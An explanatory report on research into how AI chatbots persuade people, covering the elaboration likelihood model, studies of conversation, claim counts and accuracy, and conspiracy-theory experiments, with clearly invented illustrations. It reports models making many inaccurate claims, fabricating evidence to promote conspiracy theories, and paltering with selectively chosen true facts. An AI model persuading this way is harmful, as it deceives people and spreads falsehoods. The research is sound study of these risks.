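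When motivation and ability are both high, people take the *central route*. They examine the arguments, and their attitude depends on what they think as they do. Someone who mostly thinks "that's true" moves towards the message's position, while someone who mostly thinks of objections keeps their view or moves further away. When either motivation or ability is low, people take the *peripheral route* and rely on cues, such as how expert the speaker seems. The routes are the ends of a continuum, so most people do some of both.

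The theory's central prediction concerns the strength of arguments. A strong argument, in this sense, produces mainly favourable thoughts when people consider it carefully, and a weak one produces mainly objections. Hard thinking should therefore make strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, as in these invented results:

| Invented shift in attitude | Little thought | Hard thought |
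|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 6 pp | 10 pp |
| Weak arguments | 4 pp | 0 pp |

The average shift is 5 pp in both columns. An experiment that mixed strong and weak arguments and compared only the average shifts under little and hard thought would find no difference, even though thinking mattered a great deal. The evidence for the theory is that the gap between strong and weak arguments grows from 2 pp with little thought to 10 pp with hard thought.

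Researchers usually identify strong arguments by asking a separate group to think about them. An argument can pass that test and still be unsound, so strength in this sense is not quite the same as argument quality, which is how well the reasons support the conclusion.

The theory also predicts that attitudes people form through scrutiny last longer and guide behaviour better. The petition experiments don't settle the prediction about behaviour, because their averages don't show what the people whose attitudes changed went on to do.

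### One list of facts, two routes

Suppose the chatbot gives Marta twelve accident figures. If she has time to go through them, she may notice that nine come from main roads in other cities and ignore those. The other three persuade her a little. She has judged the figures as arguments, so the three relevant ones alone would have persuaded her just as much.

One evening when she is tired, she skims the same list and concludes that anyone with so many figures must have a point. The length of the list is then a cue, and twelve irrelevant figures would have persuaded her just as well. The list might also change how hard she thinks, if one surprising figure interests her or the number of figures makes her give up.

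Carrillo and colleagues make the same point about emotional language, which can be part of the argument for people who are thinking hard and a cue for people who are not. They add that chatbots provide plenty of both arguments and cues, since they offer reasons and explanations but also write fluently, reply at once and sound confident. So when a chatbot that states more facts persuades more people, the result alone does not show that anyone examined the facts.

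### Four kinds of AI message

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used conversation as a way to increase elaboration. They ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024 with American adults. The first (1,862 people) was about immigration, and the second (1,819 people) was about teachers bringing their social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against the opinion each person had given at the start, in one of four randomly assigned ways:

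- **Generic message:** GPT-4 wrote a single text without any information about the reader.
- **Targeted message:** GPT-4 wrote a single text to suit the reader's background and views.
- **Direct conversation:** GPT-4 argued its side over six turns. It had the person's background here too.
- **Motivational interview:** GPT-4 spent six turns asking questions that might lead people to find their own reasons for changing their minds. It had instructions not to introduce new arguments.

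The control groups read or chatted about board games. The researchers expected the four methods to be increasingly persuasive in the order listed. They expected the motivational interview to be the most persuasive because people may resist arguments that come from someone else.

The methods generally shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and people became more willing to vote for a candidate who held the AI's position. But the direct conversation was not detectably more persuasive than either single message. The motivational interview often did worst, and on immigration it had no detectable effect.

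The fairest test of conversation is to compare it with the targeted message, because GPT-4 was given the person's background in both. To check whether the formats made similar arguments, the researchers had another model summarise each text in one sentence. The summaries largely overlapped across formats, so the conversations seem to have made much the same main argument as the single texts. One-sentence summaries can't show whether the conversations also contained more supporting detail.

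Argyle and colleagues conclude that the theory may need revising or replacing, but they warn against reading too much into their results. They note that other ways of encouraging elaboration might work, and that people may be more motivated in ordinary life than in an experiment.

The theory does not predict that more elaboration always increases persuasion, so finding no average gain does not contradict it. If GPT-4's arguments were a mixture of strong and weak, or only moderately good, thinking hard about them could have increased and reduced persuasion by equal amounts. The experiments could not detect this because they varied the format but not the strength of the arguments.

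### A larger study in which conversation helped

In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations to a static 200-word persuasive message. With GPT-4o, conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message (a difference of 2.9 percentage points), and with GPT-4.5 it was 52% more persuasive (3.6 percentage points).

These results conflict less with those of Argyle and colleagues than they seem to. Suppose conversation had the same proportional advantage in the American experiments, where the effects were between 2.5 and 4 pp. The expected gain would then lie between

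2.5 × 0.41 ≈ 1.0 pp and 4 × 0.52 ≈ 2.1 pp

Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 percentage points, so they could easily have missed an advantage in the lower half of this range. But there is no sign of one in their estimates, since the single messages sometimes did slightly better than the conversations.

The percentages also imply that the static texts in the larger study shifted attitudes by about 7 pp (2.9 ÷ 0.41, or 3.6 ÷ 0.52), roughly twice as much as the messages in the American experiments. Something other than conversation must therefore explain part of the difference between the studies. The choice of issues may be one reason. Argyle and colleagues picked two subjects because they divide Americans sharply, while people probably had weaker opinions on many of the 707 British issues. The newer models may also have written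 better texts.

Other differences could explain why conversation itself helped more in the larger study:

- **Time:** the British conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The American participants spent between a few seconds and a few minutes on their message or conversation.
- **Instructions:** Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. Some of the British prompts told the model to supply facts and evidence.
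- **Choice:** the American participants had to complete exactly six turns. The British ones could stop early or carry on if they had more to ask.

Each of these could make a conversation more persuasive without making anyone think harder. In nine minutes, for example, a model can provide far more information than fits into 200 words. To separate the effect of the content from the effect of taking turns, researchers could give some participants the transcript of another person's conversation. These participants would see the same arguments at the same length but would not have to reply.

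### Whether taking turns makes people think harder

There are good reasons to expect a conversation with AI to encourage some effortful thinking. Argyle and colleagues list the expectation of having to respond among the conditions that encourage elaboration, and it is hard to answer a question about an argument without having read it. People can also ask about the part they doubt, which they cannot do with a leaflet.

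People can take turns in a conversation with very little thought. In the first reliance experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations contained about six messages and lasted 1.2 minutes on average. That is enough time to read a few short replies and type a brief question, but it leaves little time to check an argument about physics.

Conversation may reduce the mental work a person does. People who doubt something in a leaflet have to settle the doubt alone, but in a chat they can state it and wait for a reply. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, describe the AI as doing the mental work of finding and assembling the evidence. If so, a conversation could change someone's mind because it saves them effort.

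Taking turns also alters the social situation, since people may feel they should be polite, pay attention or defend what they have just written. So turn-taking is a poor way to manipulate effort unless researchers check that it changed how hard people thought. They could ask participants to list their thoughts during the conversation, or test whether they remember the arguments. Argyle and colleagues describe follow-up questions about people's confidence in their views and how persuasive the AI seemed, but not about how hard they had thought.

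The motivational interviews, which left most of the reasoning to participants and gave them no new arguments, tended to persuade least. Perhaps people who reflect on a familiar subject mostly find the reasons they already had, or perhaps these participants gave short answers and reflected very little.

### Conflicting results on need for cognition

Some researchers have compared people who differ in how much they enjoy thinking, instead of trying to make people think harder. The two main results with AI point in opposite directions. They come from the reliance experiments of Jones and colleagues and from Talk2AI, in which Carrillo and colleagues had Italian adults talk to a model once a week for four weeks.

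| | Jones and colleagues | Carrillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Students at one US university | 770 Italian adults |
| Subjects | Factual questions with a correct answer | Climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation |
| Contact with AI | Up to five short conversations in one session | Four weekly conversations of ten turns |
| Need for cognition measured | After the conversations | Before each conversation |
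| Outcome | Change in answer and in confidence | How much people felt their views had changed |
| People with a high need for cognition | Harder to persuade | Reported more change |

In the first three reliance experiments combined, each additional standard deviation of need for cognition went with a 3.9-point lower rate of switching to the AI's answer and a 3.6-point smaller shift in confidence towards it. After the researchers corrected for having tested ten traits, which makes a chance finding more likely, the confidence result remained clear (p = .009) and the switching result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = .054). People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, so willingness to think may have protected people more than expertise did.

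Because participants described themselves after the conversations, the result could partly reflect how the conversations affected their view of themselves. Students who had just held out against the AI may have felt more like careful thinkers than those who had just learned that it had fooled them.

The larger problem with Talk2AI is its outcome, which is people's own reports of change. Carrillo and colleagues treat these reports as a sense of having been influenced, not as a measure of lasting change in belief. People's conviction in their original arguments stayed mostly stable over the four weeks. Someone who enjoys thinking might notice a good point, give the AI credit for it and keep the same opinion.

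The sample may also matter. Only 814 of the 2,545 people invited completed all four sessions, and people who dislike effortful thinking may have been more likely to drop out. During the first three turns, the website offered everyone ready-made challenges such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which could have led even reluctant thinkers to question the AI. Need for cognition was one of several traits associated with reported change, and trust in language models had the strongest association. The main paper gives no effect size for need for cognition.

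Both results could be true. In the elaboration likelihood model, people who like to think should resist weak arguments and accept strong ones. The AI in the reliance experiments often argued for false answers, and always did in the last conversation of the third experiment, so resisting it was the right response in those cases. Jones and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI's answer was true, but they do not report whether the same people were easier to persuade when the AI was right, which would help test this explanation.

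### Arguing back, and who people think they are talking to

Coming up with counterarguments is a form of elaboration, and people may do less of it with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) summarises experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were chatting with an AI and others with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the person's opinion. Participants who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

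Tomaino attributes this to a belief that arguing with an AI is pointless. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said this was because AI could not really hold an opinion or because its position was fixed in its programming. The summary gives no effect sizes.

If this explanation is right, AI persuades partly because people think less about the arguments, contrary to the idea that conversation works by making them think. According to the elaboration likelihood model, such changes of mind should also be short-lived. But two experiments on conspiracy theories did not find the same advantage for AI.

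Boissin and colleagues had 955 people describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject. GPT-4o then argued against it in a two-round conversation. The researchers introduced the model either as an AI or as an "expert", and gave it either a neutral or a more human style. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100 and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference.

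Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in a way that implied a human, 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Belief change did not detectably differ between those who thought their partner was human and those who recognised the AI. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, because people who found the conversation unconvincing may have been more likely to suspect an AI.

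The researchers also analysed what participants wrote. People who believed they were talking to an AI used a slightly narrower vocabulary, but they used words that link arguments about as often as the others did. This does not support the idea that they argued less, although counting such words is a crude measure of counterarguments.

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), participants debated a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 when they believed they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected the AI label to help. Counterarguing was slightly higher with the AI label, but the difference was not clear (p = .06). Participants also considered the supposed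 human more neutral, and this seemed to account for much of the difference in how far their confidence fell.

One weakness of this comparison is that the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, while no matching exclusion was possible in the AI group. Those 87 may have been more suspicious in general and so harder to persuade. They resembled the remaining participants in age, education and initial belief, but none of these is a measure of suspicion.

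| Experiments | Subject | Supposed human partner | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Everyday opinions | Another participant | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | An "expert" | No detectable difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | A student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human |

The choice of subject may explain some of the disagreement. People who believe in a COVID-19 conspiracy have more reason to argue with an AI than people discussing exercise times, which few care much about. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the source when their health is at stake, and that opinions of chatbots had worsened by the time of their experiment. The human partner's expertise does not explain the results, because an AI should compare worst with an expert and best with a student,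 and the results do not follow that pattern.

Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result does not mean the source never matters. People's beliefs about a particular AI can change its effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a model became less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. The stronger of two treatments also lowered their ratings of its persuasiveness by 0.31 SD.

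### How people resisted a debunking chatbot

Average results do not show which participants argued back and kept their beliefs. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own analysis of conversations from a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which a chatbot known as DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories they had named themselves. Wardle and colleagues found that resistance was especially important among the participants most invested in their theory.

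Some of these people dismissed the chatbot for faults they would criticise in a person, such as being naive or gullible. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. Another said the chatbot could not recognise nuance and believed whatever it read. They saw human qualities in the chatbot and treated them as reasons to ignore it, although researchers usually expect such qualities to make people trust a machine more.

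With a remark like the one about sunshine and rainbows, a person can reject every fact without considering any. In the elaboration likelihood model, the chatbot's apparent naivety is a cue that counts against the message. But another participant objected that official government sources were no proof of openness. That objection addresses the evidence, and someone who thinks hard about a debunking message could well raise it. Resistance can therefore come from too little scrutiny or from scrutiny aimed only at the other side. Argyle and colleagues note that people who think hard about unwelcome information may use that effort to defend what they already believe.

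Wardle and colleagues argue that effects attributed to arguments in experiments may instead depend on how people picture the chatbot. The average effects still hold because they rest on random assignment, but this possibility limits what they can explain. The transcripts also contain only what people typed, and someone who writes "interesting" may be silently listing objections that the transcript doesn't show.

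### True and false answers as a stand-in for strong and weak arguments

The reliance experiments come closest to testing the theory's central prediction. True answers are usually easier to defend than false ones, so people who can scrutinise an argument should accept true answers more often, while people who can't should accept both about equally.

Jones and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they combined all four experiments. Among participants who were 50% confident in their first answer, the AI was about as persuasive with false answers as with true ones. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive with true answers. When people saw only a one-line hint, with no argument to examine, true answers had no such advantage.

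However, the researchers did not assign people to be confident, and confidence is only a rough sign of ability. The AI may also have argued less well for false answers. It abandoned its position in 8% of the conversations where it argued for a false answer, but almost never when it argued for a correct one. Excluding the conversations where it gave up its position did not weaken the link with confidence.

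Jones and colleagues' prediction about motivation was less successful. They expected an assistant with a record of errors to make people wary, so that they would examine its arguments and accept the true ones more readily than the false ones. In the first experiment, people did not become more discerning with the unreliable assistant. The difference in confidence compared with the helpful assistant was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

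### A decisive test

A proper test would randomly and separately vary the strength of the arguments and how much effort people put into thinking about them. Petty and Cacioppo did this with American students in the 1980s and earlier. In one well-known design, students heard strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory exam, which would start either soon enough to affect them or in ten years. The strength of the arguments made more difference to the students who might have to take the exam.

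An experiment with AI could vary participants' motivation to think carefully by telling half of them that a policy will apply in their own town next year, and the other half that it may apply elsewhere in a decade. To vary their ability to think carefully instead, researchers could ask half of them to remember an eight-digit number during the conversation. Strong and weak arguments would need the same length, tone and number of facts, so that the weak arguments did not also offer fewer superficial cues.

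The result that matters is how much more the strength of the arguments counts when people think hard:

(strong − weak, with hard thought) − (strong − weak, with little thought)

In the invented table above, this is 10 − 2 = 8 pp. Such a difference between differences takes a large sample to measure. Suppose the true value is 4 pp and, after adjusting for people's first ratings, answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it, each of the four groups would need about

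4 × 20² × 2.8² ÷ 4² ≈ 784 people

or some 3,100 in total. (The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of detection.) Running the same test with static messages as well would double this to about 6,300, which is still less than a tenth of the 707-issue study. It would show whether conversation makes people more sensitive to the strength of arguments, as it should if it makes them think.

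Keeping the weak arguments weak would be the hardest part of such an experiment. When a participant points out a flaw, a live model may produce a better argument than the one the researchers assigned. One solution is to restrict the model to a fixed set of arguments that other people have already rated, and let it choose only which to use and when. The researchers would also need to explain to participants afterwards what was wrong with the weak arguments, since some people would have believed them.

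## Argument quality, number of claims and accuracy

People can mean at least four different things when they call an argument good:

- **Logical support:** if the reasons are true, the conclusion follows or becomes much more likely. This is argument quality in the strict sense.
- **True premises:** the reasons are accurate.
- **Number of claims:** the argument contains many statements that someone could fact-check, whether or not they are true.
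- **Felt strength:** the listener finds it convincing.

Here are two invented arguments for closing the road outside the school of Marta's children:

1. "Nearly all injuries to pupils happen on this road at drop-off time. Cars cause them all. So closing the road to cars each morning would prevent nearly all the injuries."
2. "The school has 412 pupils. The road is six metres wide. The council has closed nine other roads since 2021, and 64% of parents own a bicycle. So closing the road would prevent nearly all the injuries."

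Suppose most injuries actually happen in the playground. The first argument then has strong logical support but a false premise. The four claims in the second argument may all be true, but they have almost nothing to do with injuries. Marta might still find the second argument more convincing because it sounds well researched.

In the main experiments on AI, researchers counted claims, checked their accuracy and asked participants how strong the arguments seemed, but did not measure how well the claims logically supported the conclusions. There is therefore better evidence that AI persuades people by giving many facts than by giving good arguments.

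### What made models more persuasive

In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 pp |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 pp |
| Sending the most promising of several draft replies: open models | 2.3 pp |
| Sending the most promising of several draft replies: commercial models | 0.6 pp |
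| Instructions to supply facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 pp |
| Using information about the participant | 0.4 pp |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference between them presumably comes from how OpenAI trained the model after its initial training. That difference is larger than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power (3.2 pp).

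The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 drafts and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 percentage points, matching the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no detectable difference.

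Telling the model to supply information worked best of the eight strategies, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the participant's moral values did worse than this basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the participant's own views. In the later petition experiments, however, information about the issue gained the fewest signatures.

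The researchers had GPT-4o count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade more (r = 0.76), though this correlation is imprecise (95% interval 0.05 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across every combination of model, training and instructions, and 75% among commercial models.

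The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the study shows that asking for information made these models more persuasive, but not that the number of claims was the reason. A model asked for information may also pick more relevant evidence or explain it better.

### More claims and a smaller share of true ones

Hackenburg and colleagues used another version of GPT-4o, with web search, to rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (r = 0.84). The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

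The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o had instructions to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But it also made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. Taking 25 and 10 as round figures:

With the information instructions: 25 × 0.62 ≈ 16 accurate claims and 9 inaccurate ones

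With other instructions: 10 × 0.78 ≈ 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones

So participants heard about twice as many true claims as well as four times as many false ones.

The researchers also selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training and instructions. These shifted attitudes by 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp on average. They averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

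The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information did not detectably change its persuasiveness (−0.7 pp, p = .16). But this instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 pp, so it was a weak test of whether lying increases persuasiveness. The false claims were more likely a by-product, because a model that has to produce many facts will get more of them wrong.

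### Claim counts in the contest with experts

In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to short messages written at human speed, it made about 12 and lost its lead over the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. A line fitted to the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89), and one fitted to the number of accurate claims accounted for 75% (R² = 0.75). They take this to suggest that claims persuade whether or not they are accurate.

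With only 13 groups, the two correlations are limited evidence on their own. Fisher's method gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.67 to 0.97 for all claims and 0.36 to 0.92 for accurate ones. But other results from the contest are consistent with them. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly associated with persuasion, and with participants' sense of having learned a lot. Participants also seemed almost unable to notice falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how much participants felt their partner had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05).

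The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, so the AI didn't seem to be more persuasive merely because it wrote more. The number of claims also helped explain why some human persuaders did better than others. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher asked why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not humans. Facts may work for humans too, but humans can't produce nearly as many in a short chat.

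The slowed-down AI made 12 claims but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, which fits poorly with the claim-count explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to 4.6. The AI's slow replies cannot explain the result, because the debaters took slightly longer to reply. Either the debaters' claims were more effective, or the debaters persuaded people in ways that the number of claims does not measure.

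### Why more claims might persuade more

Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations, which their data cannot separate:

- **Adding up:** each claim moves the listener a little further.
- **Finding the right claim:** with more claims, there is a better chance that one of them suits this particular listener.
- **Number as a cue:** the listener assumes that a case with so many claims behind it must be strong.

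Suppose that each claim has a 5% chance of being the one that would win Marta over. The chance that she hears at least one such claim is:

With 12 claims: 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

With 37 claims: 1 − 0.95³⁷ ≈ 85%

Another 25 claims would raise this only to 96%, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. The contest data are compatible with these diminishing returns, but also with the other two explanations, that listeners get tired of adding up evidence and that 62 claims don't seem much more impressive than 37.

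If people treat the number of claims only as a cue, as Marta did when she skimmed the list of accident figures, they are not responding to argument quality. Adding up claims is a response to quality only if people give more weight to claims that support the conclusion better. Someone who gives the parents' bicycles as much weight as the accident figures is just counting claims. Finding the right claim is a response to quality if the claim answers a real doubt with a relevant reason, but not if it merely appeals to a prejudice.

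People who fail to notice falsehoods may still be sensitive to argument quality. If Marta believes the false statement about where pupils get hurt, she has a good reason to support the closure. She is wrong about the premise but right that it would support the closure if it were true.

### Election conversations without facts

Another way to find out what facts contribute is to have the model argue without them. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, did this in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people), but not in their experiment before the 2024 US presidential election (2,306 people). Each participant talked to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and rated their preference between the two from 0 to 100.

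| Experiment by Lin and colleagues | Effect with facts | Effect without facts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Canada | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

These effects are the difference between people who heard the case for one candidate and people who heard the case for the other. In Canada and Poland, each case moved people by about 5 points, so the 10-point effects are not directly comparable with effects measured against a neutral chat.

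When researchers told the model not to use facts, the effect fell by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. But they also told it not to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking" or other persuasion based on reasons. The resulting conversations contained less evidence, fewer answers to likely objections and fewer questions that might make people think. The experiments therefore show that facts and reasoning together matter a great deal, but they don't separate the effect of fewer claims from the effect of worse arguments.

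*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* also objects that banning facts may make a model perform worse in general. One result from Poland counts against this. For another group of participants, Lin and colleagues banned the model just as forcefully from tailoring its messages to the participant, and the effect fell by only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. However, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 2.9, so this is only a rough check.

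In the US experiment, statements supporting Donald Trump scored 22.5 points lower for accuracy, out of 100, than those supporting Kamala Harris. Yet the share of people intending to vote for the candidate the model argued for rose by similar amounts, 1.4 percentage points for Trump and 2.1 for Harris. This fits the idea that listeners don't notice inaccuracy, although one candidate may have been easier to argue for.

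The accuracy scores also partly reflect one-sidedness. The fact-checking model gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's transparency and to another praising Trump's integrity, and its explanations for both scores cited bias. Still, a politically balanced group of 801 laypeople broadly agreed with its assessments of all 80 statements they saw.

### Instructions to supply information do not help every model

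*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tests the 707-issue study's information instructions on newer models. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to supply information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4, first experiment | 14.8 | 15.6 |
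| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, second experiment | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The instructions made no clear difference on average. The paper describes them as helping Claude and Grok and hurting GPT, but the evidence that they hurt GPT is stronger than the evidence that they helped the other two. In the first experiment, the gains of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points could easily be due to chance, but GPT-4.1's fall of 4.4 points was probably a real effect. GPT-5's effect fell by almost half with the instructions.

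The researchers also had a model rate how prominent various strategies were in 4,790 conversations. Conversations that relied more on sources and numbers did not change attitudes detectably more. The strongest association was with suggesting concrete actions, such as calling a state representative. GPT-5 did this most when its only instruction was to persuade.

These associations do not show what caused the persuasion. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative because the person has already been persuaded, and it may give more evidence to people who keep objecting, which would hide any benefit of the evidence. The study used ratings of how prominent the sources and numbers were, not counts of claims, so it does not directly contradict the earlier claim counts. It does show that telling a model to supply information does not reliably make it more persuasive.

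The choice of topics may matter too. This study covered only the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, both familiar in the United States, so participants may already have known many of the facts.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If people respond to how well the evidence supports a conclusion, true conclusions should be easier to argue for than false ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. A later fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

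| Model in the experiments by Costello and colleagues | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: ordinary GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

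The figures are points out of 100. There was no neutral group, because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change after an unrelated chat.

In the first two experiments, promoting a theory worked about as well on average as debunking it, but debunking produced very large changes more often. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points towards the model's side after debunking, compared with 7% after promotion.

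Participants in the first experiment also rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.1 compared with 3.8 on a five-point scale), although 26.5% of the claims in the arguments for were false, compared with 11.8% in the arguments against. The second experiment showed the same preference. However, the same paper's pooled analysis of all four experiments reports higher ratings for the arguments against, and the paper does not explain the conflict.

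### Requiring the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the effect of promoting the theories fell by almost two-thirds. Debunking them remained about as effective as before.

Part of the fall occurred because the model stopped promoting the theory. In 14.8% of these conversations it did not argue for the theory and often ended up arguing against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. If *x* is the average effect in the other 85.2%, then:

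0.852 × *x* + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 4.55

*x* ≈ 7.8 points

So even when the model did promote the theory, it raised belief by about 8 points instead of 12. Yet the number of relevant claims per conversation, averaged over promotion and debunking, fell only slightly, from 12.6 to 12.0. This is the best sign in these experiments that people respond to more than the number of claims.

The weaker effect may even be a sign that participants respond to argument quality. A false theory has little good evidence behind it, so a model that has to be accurate cannot use the most relevant claims. An invented government memo about spraying chemicals from aircraft would strongly support the chemtrail theory if it were real, while the true statement that governments have kept other secrets supports it only weakly. If this explains the weaker effect, participants noticed the difference in support even though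 they could not tell which claims were true.

But accurate claims may also have been less surprising or more cautiously worded. The groups compared were recruited separately, and the model may have kept promoting mainly the theories that were easiest to defend.

The model could do harm even when its claims were accurate, because true statements can mislead when someone selects them carefully or leaves out the context. This is called *paltering*. In the quarter of promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, the premises were mostly true, but participants' belief in the mostly false conclusions still rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points in the first three experiments.

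The fourth experiment allowed the models to invent evidence. When promoting theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time, Grok 4 82% and Gemini 3 Pro 89%, yet Claude raised belief the most. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

After the promoting conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and they used a model to rebut the AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

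### What people would post

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 pp, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 pp. After promotion, the share who would post in favour rose by only 8.8 pp with Claude and 8.5 pp with Grok, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from zero.

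Debunking had this advantage even among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. Participants only reported their intentions and did not post anything, but this is another case in which a change in belief did not reliably predict what people said they would do.

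### Separating volume from quality

Several kinds of experiment suggest that making more claims persuades people more, but none of them changed only the number of claims. Extra claims therefore probably persuade people by themselves.

A direct test could give everyone the same 12 relevant claims about a policy. One group would hear nothing more, a second would hear 25 further relevant claims, and a third would hear 25 true but irrelevant ones, like the width of Marta's road. If the irrelevant claims persuaded people as much as the relevant ones, that would suggest people were using the number of claims as a cue. If only the relevant claims added to persuasion, that would suggest people were responding to what the claims support.

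## Confident, complex and emotional wording

The AI that made the most claims in these experiments also wrote differently from the people it beat, so its wording might explain some of its success. *Linguistic style* is whatever a writer could change in a text while leaving every claim the same. One way to test for it is to ask whether a fact-checker would need the same evidence for both versions. Suppose a chatbot wants to tell Marta about another school that closed its road:

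- **Hedged:** "I think injuries fell by a third after the road closed, though I'm not certain."
- **Confident:** "Injuries definitely fell by a third after the road closed. There is absolutely no doubt about it."
- **Emotional:** "Thank goodness, those heartbreaking injuries fell by a third after the road finally closed."

A fact-checker would look up the same injury figures for all three. Adding a story about one injured child would fail the test, because the story is a new claim.

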